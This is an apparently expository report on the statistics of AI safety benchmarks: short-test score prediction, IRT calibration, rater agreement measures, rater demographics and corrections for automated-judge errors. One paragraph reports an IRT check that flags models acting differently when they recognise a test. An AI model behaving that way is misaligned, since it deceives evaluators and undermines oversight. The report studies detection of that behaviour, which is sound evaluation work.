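Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting a full benchmark score from 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, mostly of general ability, and at least 84 models for each. When they split the models at random, nearly every method beat the plain average of 50 random items. The better of two methods based on IRT cut the average error by 30%. A simpler method, which predicted the full score from 50 random items using a regression on the other models' results, cut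 it by 37%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how the items relate to the full score, and the choice of items mattered little.

When they calibrated on weaker models and predicted the scores of the strongest, most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. The methods relied on new models behaving like the ones used for calibration. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same on seven datasets. It calibrated on models from the bottom half or the bottom 70% of the ranking and tested on the top 30%. The plain average of a random sample beat all but one method.

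The exception in both papers starts from the plain average and adds a correction. If a model answers *n* random items out of *N*,

estimate = average on the *n* items + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (predicted average on the other items − predicted average on the *n* items).

If the old models' results predict the new model's well, the correction adjusts for a sample that happened to be easy or hard. If the predictions are useless, the two predicted averages roughly cancel out, leaving an estimate close to the plain average. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

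The evidence comes mainly from tests of knowledge and skill, but the same problem arises when a new model is safer than its predecessors. It may be worse in that case, because items that separated the older models tell us little about a model that passes nearly all of them. An evaluator who wants the new model's score on a 300-item benchmark should run all 300 items.

### Items that favour one family of models

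Comparing two models on one scale assumes that each item is equally hard for models of equal ability. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, and *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for tests designed specifically for AI, describes it as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. An item violates it if, for example, one developer has trained its models on that exact request, so they pass the item more often than their general ability would predict.

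Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much such items affect rankings. DIF stands for *differential item functioning*, the technical name for an item that behaves differently across groups at equal ability. They used the responses of thousands of models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) to five tests of general ability:

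1. Divide the models into two halves, keeping all models uploaded by the same owner together.
2. In one half, estimate how much each item favours some families after allowing for differences in ability.
3. Keep the half of the items with the smallest family effects, weighted to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty.
4. Score the other half of the models on these items, and compare their order with the order on the full test.
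5. Repeat with random sets of items of the same size and mix, to see how many changes a shorter test would cause anyway.

The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed places on four of the five tests. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with the random sets. On the fifth test, these pairs changed places no more often than with the random sets.

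No family gained consistently, and Zheng and Yang don't argue that the reduced tests are fairer. The items they removed may reflect real differences in skill that their adjustment missed. Their result is still a reason to be cautious about small gaps between models from different developers. When they included all pairs up to five points apart, the excess on the four tests was still 5 to 19 points, so it could matter for a 3-point gap like the one between A and B. They did not study safety tests, where family effects could be larger or smaller.

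IRT can also flag a model with an improbable pattern of responses, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. Such a pattern may mean that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench items, this check flagged at least 80% of the runs at a 10% false-positive rate. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the models were extra cautious throughout.

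### How many models calibration needs

The usual advice in human testing is to have at least 500 test-takers for a two-parameter model, according to *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*. Both 2026 safety studies had far fewer. Calibrations of AI benchmarks typically use a few dozen or a few hundred test-takers and thousands of questions, whereas a school exam has many more test-takers than questions.

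*Estimability before accuracy*, a simulation of classroom tests, gives an idea of the cost. The true discriminations went no higher than about 2. With complete data, the typical errors were:

| Test-takers | Error in discrimination | Error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

In a simulation with 40 test-takers, the error in estimated discrimination was more than half the highest true value. Difficulty is easier to estimate. The simulation concerned pupils rather than AI models. These figures also exclude runs in which the software found no acceptable solution, which were far more common with 40 test-takers.

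Estimates of discrimination tend to be too high in small samples of models because some items happen to divide the models perfectly. If every model above some level of ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best-fitting value of *a* is infinite. An evaluator who picks the items with the highest estimates therefore picks many whose estimates are high by chance.

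This is why the items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked using one half of their models lost most of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding priors that make extreme values less plausible raised the share of discrimination that the items kept from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) also recommends a method of this kind for small samples. Its version uses the data to estimate how widely the item parameters vary, instead of fixing this in advance.

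Priors reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or when their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods compared, and most of the AI models cluster near the top on Anthropic's hostile conversations.

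A study can also have fewer independent test-takers than its model count suggests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used IRT to analyse 61 model configurations, but these were 16 models run at different randomness settings. Two configurations of the same model differed in ability by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar jailbreak rates. The study therefore had about 16 independent test-takers for calibration.

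Related models are less alike than that, but still not independent. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. A random split puts some Qwen models in the calibration set and others in the test set, which probably makes the short tests seem to work better than they would for a model from a new developer. Holding out whole families from calibration would be a stricter check.

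Calibrating a 300-item benchmark on 200 models takes 60,000 labelled responses. At the price paid for StrongREJECT's human ratings, labelling them by hand would cost about $110,000, so in practice an automated judge has to do it. Evaluators could share the work if developers published the result for every item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes. Spagliardi and colleagues took the results for four of their six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Calibration is also a recurring expense. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) notes that evaluators have to replenish and recalibrate their items over time.

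Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT is most worthwhile when evaluators will reuse a benchmark on many models, or when each response is expensive. They suggest running every item for a one-off test or a benchmark with few items. That advice fits the comparison of A and B. Calibration could still help whoever writes the next benchmark, since the estimated difficulties would show whether it has enough items that models as safe as A and B sometimes fail.

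## Agreement between human raters

Suppose a history teacher asks a model which slurs appeared in 1930s propaganda, so that pupils can recognise them. The model lists six and explains how newspapers used each one. A rater would mark this response unsafe under a rule against offensive language, but safe under a rule against demeaning anyone. Both rules are sensible, and a rater without a written rule has to guess which one applies.

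Even a written rule can be ambiguous. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a model may quote such language for teaching. The translations that lowered GPT-5.5's score on hateful content raise a similar problem, since labelling content hateful doesn't settle whether a model may translate it.

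### Three measures of agreement

Two raters label the same 300 responses from model A. They agree that 6 are unsafe and 282 are safe. They disagree on the other 12, of which each rater labels 6 unsafe.

*Raw agreement* is the share of responses that the raters label the same way, here 288 of 300, or 96%. It requires no assumptions, but it includes agreement by chance. If each rater flagged a random 4% of the responses, they would agree 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.3% of the time.

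*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₑ = *u*₁*u*₂ + (1 − *u*₁)(1 − *u*₂).

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the shares of responses that each rater calls unsafe, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative below that. In the example, kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48.

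Kappa applies to two raters who label every response independently. It takes each rater's strictness as given, so it can miss a large difference in strictness. If one rater had flagged all 12 disputed responses, that rater would report a failure rate of 6% and the other 2%, but kappa would still be about 0.48.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

When every response has the same number of labels, *D*ₒ is the share of label pairs on the same response that differ. *D*ₑ is the share that would differ if we drew pairs at random from all the labels. The two raters gave 24 "unsafe" labels out of 600, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 24 × 576 / (600 × 599) = 0.0769. *D*ₒ is 12/300 = 0.04, so alpha is also 0.48. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with graded scores. Because it pools everyone's labels to calculate chance agreement, it treats the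 raters as interchangeable.

### Why rare failures lower kappa

The raters agree on 96% of the responses but on only 6 of the 18 that either of them flagged. The table compares this with two other ways to reach 96%, with the disputed responses always divided evenly between the raters:

| Both unsafe | Both safe | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
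| 144 | 144 | 12 | 96% | 0.92 | 144 of 156 (92%) |
| 6 | 282 | 12 | 96% | 0.48 | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| 0 | 288 | 12 | 96% | −0.02 | 0 of 12 (0%) |

When nearly every response is safe, two raters will agree on most of them whatever their skill. Here, chance agreement is 92%. The raters split on 12 responses and agreed on the other 96%, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so alpha is about 0.5. Vidgen and colleagues' three raters all agreed on 92% of responses, so an average pair of them agreed on 94.7%. That is less than 96%, but alpha would be higher, at roughly 0.84, because about a fifth of the responses in their study were unsafe, which makes chance agreement lower.

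Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the "kappa paradox", and they disagree about whether kappa misleads in such cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the paradox to samples where one outcome is very common or a rater strongly favours one label. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of truly unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, with independent errors. If half of the responses are unsafe, their kappa is 0.78. If 4% are unsafe, it drops to 0.57, even though the raters are just as accurate and their raw agreement rises from 89% to 96%. A benchmark's kappa can therefore fall simply because the models have become safer.

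According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, the statistician Kilem Gwet argues that kappa should not estimate chance agreement from the overall share of each label, because those shares include labels that raters chose for good reasons, and only guesses can agree by luck. Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses a much lower figure for chance agreement when one label dominates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compared several coefficients and found that AC1 stayed close to the raw agreement in a case where kappa was negative.

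This stability is a drawback when measuring a failure rate. AC1 is 0.96 whether the raters agree on 6 of the 18 flagged responses or on none. The failure rate counts only flagged responses, so raters who can't agree on a single one haven't established that the model failed at all. Kappa's low value here is a reason to doubt the flags, which are the labels that matter most. Its critics are still right that kappa doesn't measure the raters' skill alone, and that comparing kappas between benchmarks with different failure rates is unfair.

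Publishing the counts avoids the argument, and a statement like "the raters agreed on 6 of the 18 responses that at least one of them flagged" is easy to interpret, although this share also tends to fall as failures become rarer. The usual advice to calculate kappa separately for each category doesn't help, because with only two labels the kappas for "safe" and "unsafe" are identical. Counts also show how little data there is. The 95% interval for the share of flagged responses on which the raters agree runs from 16% to 56%, and for kappa it runs from about 0.23 to 0.73.

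### Mistakes and real disagreements

Low agreement can have several causes. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three, each with its own remedy:

- Raters misunderstand or botch the task. Many datasets show a prompt and a response together, and a rater may label the prompt by mistake. Better training and quality checks help.
- The rule is ambiguous, as with the teacher's slurs. Its owners need to rewrite it.
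- Raters hold different views about what is harmful. More training won't remove the difference, so someone has to decide whose views count and how.

The last two overlap, because clarifying a rule often means taking one side of a dispute about values.

Asking raters to explain themselves is expensive, and people often misreport their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's own criteria from the labels. They mark which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple model that shows which concepts lead that rater to say "unsafe". In tests with language models as raters, the simple models predicted the labels with more than 80% accuracy. They then applied the method to labels from human raters to look for misread instructions, unclear rules and differences between groups.

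The human labels came from the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), an early large-scale attempt to measure disagreement about chatbot safety. In its smaller part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the three to five that most studies collect.

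Removing careless raters didn't produce a consensus. A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five other experts had checked the label. The expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34% of the conversations, with 30% labelled unsafe only by the expert and 4% only by the crowd. The failure rate would therefore be 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels than with the crowd's, almost nine times the gap between models A and B. The researchers had balanced the sample between safe and unsafe conversations, so the difference would probably be smaller on a benchmark that models rarely fail. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from noise.

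Experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports on three psychiatrists who used a shared eight-factor rubric to score 360 responses that four language models gave to invented mental health messages. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. One factor had an alpha of −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed on it less than chance would predict.

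The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit disorder. Their disagreements had a pattern. On some scores, one psychiatrist was stricter than another by an average of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Each view was coherent, which is good evidence that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the disagreements.

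The coefficients are harder to interpret. If most responses were of similar quality, the intraclass correlation would be low for much the same reason that kappa is low when failures are rare. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how widely the profession disagrees. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement exists, and it supports that claim.

### Who the raters are

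*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a DICES conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. The share who called it unsafe was 36% among the 25 White raters and 70% among the 23 Black raters.

A benchmark with three raters per response would have to turn these opinions into one label. If three people were drawn at random from the 104, there would be a 63% chance that most of them rated the response "unsafe". The chance would be 29% if all three were drawn from the White raters and 79% if all three were drawn from the Black raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the difference between groups is probably larger than usual.

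For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. They collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 prompts, paired with the images generated from them. Agreement was low, with a coefficient of 0.24, partly because the researchers had chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about.

They then simulated panels of five raters. Panels of only South Asian, only Latino or only Black raters tended to flag 24 to 28 images for bias that panels of the other raters passed, or 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. On a benchmark with as many disputed items as this one, the choice of panel could matter more than a 3-point difference between models.

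Most disagreement was within demographic groups. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among each group's members by their agreement with everyone else. For groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity alone, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.12, so people agreed with members of their own group hardly more than with outsiders. It reached about 1.4 for young Black raters. Balancing a panel by demographics is therefore worthwhile but won't capture most of the variation in opinion.

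*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' individual habits or moral values predict their labels better than demographic categories do. Collecting that information is expensive, so demographics remain a useful substitute. The paper also finds that culture affects labels even in general safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

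Groups can also differ in how they use a scale. A group that scores everything one point higher than another may still agree with it about which responses are worst. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes measuring how each group's scores change with severity, which can help distinguish a stricter threshold from a different view of what is harmful. Researchers can't make this distinction with a benchmark that collects only safe-or-unsafe labels.

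### One label or the spread of labels?

Most benchmarks take a majority vote and treat the result as the truth. This works well against careless mistakes. If each of three raters mislabels 5% of responses, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Majority voting also suits a benchmark with a detailed written rule, like SimpleSafetyTests, because a rater who ignores the rule has made an error that the other raters can outvote.

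*PluriHarms* (2026) presents the opposing view that disagreement reflects the variety of raters, the ambiguity of the task and its context, and that researchers should therefore preserve and model it. A majority vote gives the same label to a response that three of five raters call unsafe and one that all five call unsafe. If the people a response would hurt are a minority on the panel, the majority can also outvote them every time.

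The two positions apply to different claims. A majority vote of well-trained raters is a reasonable standard for the claim that a model breaks a developer's stated rule less often. If the claim is that people will find the model less harmful, the share of people who object to each response is part of the result, and a majority label leaves it out. A developer can serve readers interested in either claim by publishing each majority label with its vote count.

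### More items or more raters?

With a fixed labelling budget, a developer can collect a few ratings on many items or many ratings on a few. To estimate a plain failure rate, the developer can choose between these using the variance formula for repeated model runs, with raters in place of runs and *x* as the share of all potential raters who would call a response unsafe.

The two raters disagreed on 4% of A's responses, so E(*x*(1 − *x*)), the part of each item's variance that extra raters can reduce, is 0.02, and Var(*x*), the part they can't, is 0.0184. One rating on each of 300 items gives a standard error of 1.13 points. Three ratings on each, 900 in total, reduce it to 0.91 points, but one rating on each of 900 items reduces it to 0.65. Adding items is therefore more effective than adding raters, as it was compared with repeating runs, provided someone can write the new items and many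 different people do the rating.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each for half as many documents.

Other researchers recommend far more raters, usually because they want to measure something else. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) fitted simulations to seven datasets, mostly of offensive or abusive language, to find how much data a test would need to distinguish a model that imitated human ratings perfectly from a slightly distorted copy. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, comparing average scores took at least 25 raters per item, and some budgets worked best with 100. For a measure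 that counted only which model came closer to the human average on each item, extra items helped more than extra raters.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for categorical labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". On every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a later summary, advises adding items when checking a model against the majority vote and adding raters when trying to capture the range of opinion.

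Both studies treat each rating as independent, although the same person usually labels many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled raters as well as items, keeping each rater's labels together, and found that ignoring shared raters makes p-values too small. On a dataset of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for shared raters raised the number of ratings needed for a majority-vote comparison from 500 to 2,500.

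| Study | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homan and colleagues | Average scores | At least 25 on each of 1,000 items | Graded scores, independent ratings |
| Pandita and colleagues (2025) | The most favourable measure for each dataset | 1,000 or fewer in total, usually over 10 per item | Categories, independent ratings |
| Pandita and colleagues (2026) | Majority labels on DICES | 5,000 in total, 40 per item | One model has 30% of its labels altered at random |
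| Pandita and colleagues (2026) | Spread of labels on DICES | 1,000 in total, 100 per item | The same |

These numbers don't transfer directly to a safety benchmark. A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. Ten can be enough in the simulations because the researchers spread the worse model's errors randomly across all items, so almost any ten will reveal them. Real models fail on particular kinds of request, which ten items could easily miss. The simulations also measure how well a model reproduces human ratings, while a failure rate counts how often people object to what the model wrote. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt their method to failure rates, but their recommended numbers come from simulations of models reproducing human ratings.

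A developer with 300 finished items and money left over should consider adding more raters per item. Three to five raters can correct careless mistakes, but estimating how opinion divides on a single disputed response takes dozens.

### A different panel for models A and B

Suppose a new rater relabels every response in the running example and is exactly as strict as the original one. For model A we can use the two raters' results from the start of this section, and for model B assume a similar level of agreement:

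| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 6 | 11 |
| Only the original rater does | 6 | 10 |
| Only the new rater does | 6 | 10 |
| Both say safe | 282 | 269 |

The new rater would clear 6 of A's 12 failures and 10 of B's 21, but would flag the same number of new ones for each. The totals would stay at 12 and 21 even though 32 labels had changed, more than three times the nine-failure gap between A and B.

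If a failure counts only when both raters agree, A has 6 failures and B has 11 (unpaired p = 0.22). If it counts when either rater objects, A has 18 and B has 31 (p ≈ 0.05). If a third rater settled each disputed response as if by coin toss, B would have between 4 and 14 more failures than A about 95% of the time, and A would lose its lead only about once in a thousand times. A stays ahead under every rule, as long as the same rule applies to both models. If two companies each used their own raters, a strict panel could give A 18 failures while a lenient one gave B 11, which would reverse the ranking.

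If raters disagree about values, the choice of panel can reverse the models' order even when the same panel rates both models. Suppose A's 12 disputed responses are conversations about self-harm and B's 20 quote offensive language. A panel that is strict about self-harm and relaxed about quotation would count 18 failures for A and 11 for B. A panel with the opposite priorities would count 6 for A and 31 for B, a gap of more than four standard errors. Both panels could be careful and consistent, with a kappa near 1 among their own members.

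## Errors by automated judges

Most published failure rates now come from automated judges, which sometimes label responses differently than people would. For now, we treat the majority label of a well-trained human panel as the truth, although people disagree about many responses.

### From the observed rate to the true one

A judge can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one. Its *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags. Its *specificity*, *c*, is the share of truly safe responses that it passes. In this report, "positive" means unsafe. Papers that count a correct answer as positive swap the two terms.

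Let *p* be the model's true failure rate. The judge flags a share *s* of the unsafe responses and a share 1 − *c* of the safe ones, so the observed rate is

*r* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *c*) + (*s* + *c* − 1)*p*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

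If the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, a model that never fails would still show a failure rate of 3%, or nine false alarms in 300 responses. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers model A's failure rate from the observed 4% to (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 1.1%, and model B's from 7% to 4.6%. About nine of A's 12 flagged responses would be false alarms, even though the judge labels 97% of A's responses correctly.

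| Sensitivity | Specificity | A's true rate (observed 4%) | B's true rate (observed 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.0% | 3.5% |

When failures are rare, false alarms matter much more than misses because nearly all responses are safe. Lowering the assumed specificity from 0.97 to 0.96 brings A's corrected failure rate down to zero, while lowering the assumed sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 hardly changes the rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above 23%.

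The failures a judge misses matter more when a test records no failures. If the judge flags none of 300 responses, the 95% upper bound of 1% applies to the rate at which it flags responses. Dividing that bound by the judge's sensitivity, the share of actual failures it flags, gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. This is 1.1% for a sensitivity of 0.90 and 2% for 0.50.

If the judge makes errors at the same known rates on both models, correcting for them widens the gap between A and B from 3 points to 3.4. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the unpaired p-value stays at 0.11. The errors still make a real difference harder to detect. For true rates of 4% and 7%, the judge would report 6.5% and 9.1% on average, and an unpaired comparison would need about 1,650 items per model for 80% power, rather than the 900 needed with an error-free judge.

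Assuming a specificity of 0.97 is optimistic for some tasks. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. Their false-alarm rates on harmless conversations ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. Stronger models were not always better judges. Claude Opus 4.6 raised false alarms on 23% of these conversations, compared with 9% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

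Judges also err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they falsely reported, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from labelling some responses, especially those containing violations, so an analyst who dropped the unlabelled responses would underestimate the failure rate.

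### How many validated responses the correction needs

Analysts estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *validation set*, a collection of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose it contains 200 truly safe responses and the judge flags six of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 3%, which gives a specificity of 0.97, but the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.4% to 6.4%.

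At a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, A's corrected failure rate would be 3.0%. At 6.4%, we would expect even a perfect model to show a higher failure rate than A's observed 4%, so the formula gives a negative number, which analysts set to zero. We therefore can't tell from six false alarms whether A never fails or fails on one item in 33, even before allowing for chance in the selection of A's 300 items.

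Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these sources of uncertainty. If people found *m*₀ of the validated responses safe and *m*₁ unsafe, the standard error of the corrected rate is about

√( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

For A, with 200 safe and 50 unsafe responses in the validation set, this gives 1.9 points, compared with 1.3 if we knew the judge's error rates exactly. The term for specificity is slightly larger than the term for the benchmark, so validating more safe responses would improve A's estimate more than writing more items.

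The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also adds a few imaginary responses to each count, much like the Agresti–Coull interval. It runs from 0% to 5.2% for A and from 0.2% to 9.3% for B. Their simulations used 1,000 test responses, 200 validated ones, and a poor judge, with error rates of 10% on one kind of response and 30% on the other. Such intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

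Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between safe and unsafe responses. When the judge is fairly accurate, the shortest interval comes from

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*r* − 1) × √( (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*) ).

For A the ratio is about 13, so a validation set of 250 should have roughly 232 safe responses and 18 unsafe ones. An even split would nearly double the variance that comes from validation. The formula needs the judge's error rates, so they suggest starting with a pilot of about ten responses of each kind.

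People have to label the responses before anyone knows which are unsafe, and model A's 300 responses probably contain only three or four unsafe ones. An analyst can collect more from less safe models, but then has to assume that the judge catches A's failures as often as it catches theirs.

### When people should label the responses directly

A developer who can pay for 250 human labels could spend them on A's responses instead of on checking the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses, assuming that the judge can label an unlimited number of responses for free and that the validation set is a large random sample. Correcting the judge gives the smaller variance only if

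*p*(1 − *p*) ≥ [ (1 − *p*)*c*(1 − *c*) + *ps*(1 − *s*) ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the true failure rate has to be at least 4.4%. For a judge that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of response, it has to be at least 1%. As a rough guide, a judge must have a false-alarm rate lower than the failure rate it is measuring. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

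Judge errors also affect pass marks. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a model's true failure rate is below a chosen limit when the judge is imperfect. If a regulator sets the limit at 5%, the judge would be expected to flag 7.35% of responses (3% + 0.87 × 5%) from a model exactly at the limit. Subtracting a margin for sampling error in both the benchmark and the validation set leaves a cut-off of 4.2%. Model A passes with 12 flagged responses but would not have passed with 13, and model B does not pass. If the regulator had treated the judge's labels as correct, the cut-off would have been 2.9% and neither model would have passed.

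So the correction can work in a developer's favour, which is a reason to check the validation set carefully. Feng and colleagues warn that their method relies on the bell curve and may lose precision when failures are rare. They also want developers to choose the judge using data separate from the validation set, because the best score on that set is probably due partly to luck.

### Combining the judge's labels with human ones

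The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge. *Prediction-powered inference* uses them to estimate the failure rate directly and lets the judge refine the estimate:

estimate = human rate on the validated responses + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the validated ones).

If the judge flags a smaller share of the validated responses than of the rest, the validated ones were probably safer than average, so the method raises its estimate of the unsafe response rate. The weight on this correction, λ, is 1 in the original method. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. If the judge's labels don't help predict the human labels, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

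Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels, even the original PPI method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. PPI++ has a smaller variance still, matching the lowest that any method can achieve with the same data. In their simulations of sets of 2,000 responses with 20 to 200 human labels, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge was right 60% of the time.

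A similar pattern appeared in 414 to 494 real votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with about a tenth of the votes used as the validation set. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is almost uninformative, and 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and two equivalent methods. But the textbook formula gives a width of only 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes in the validation set alone. The judges were barely better than guessing on some pairs of models, and seem to have added nothing.

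Better judges help, but less when failures are rare. With our judge and unlimited machine-labelled responses, 100 human labels would be as informative as about 204 without the judge for model B, but only 129 for model A, where most of the judge's flags are false alarms. The simulations by Chen and colleagues didn't test true failure rates below 10%, so they don't show how well the intervals work at model A's failure rate.

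Lee and colleagues defend the older Rogan–Gladen correction on different grounds. Prediction-powered inference needs the validated responses to be a random sample of the responses being tested. If the validation set has a higher failure rate than the benchmark, for instance because it came from less safe models, the estimate is biased. Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased in large samples, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

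A developer who can have people label a random sample of each model's responses should use PPI++. One who has to rely on a validation set from elsewhere should use Rogan–Gladen, but that correction is reliable only to the extent that the judge's error rates are similar from model to model.

### A judge that treats two models differently

Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.99 on A's responses and 0.96 on B's, perhaps because B adds a long warning to its refusals that the judge mistakes for harmful detail. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, A's observed rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of 3.4%, and B's 7% to 3.5%. Almost all of the observed difference comes from the judge's errors, and a larger benchmark would only make that difference look more certain.

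*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) has a measured case. The study compared AI agents answering emails with and without a memory of earlier messages, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge. A person then checked the labels on 855 pairs of responses:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses that the judge flagged | 79 of 83 (95%) | 175 of 177 (99%) |
| Safe responses that the judge passed | 737 of 772 (95%) | 566 of 678 (83%) |
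| Failure rate according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Failure rate according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% |

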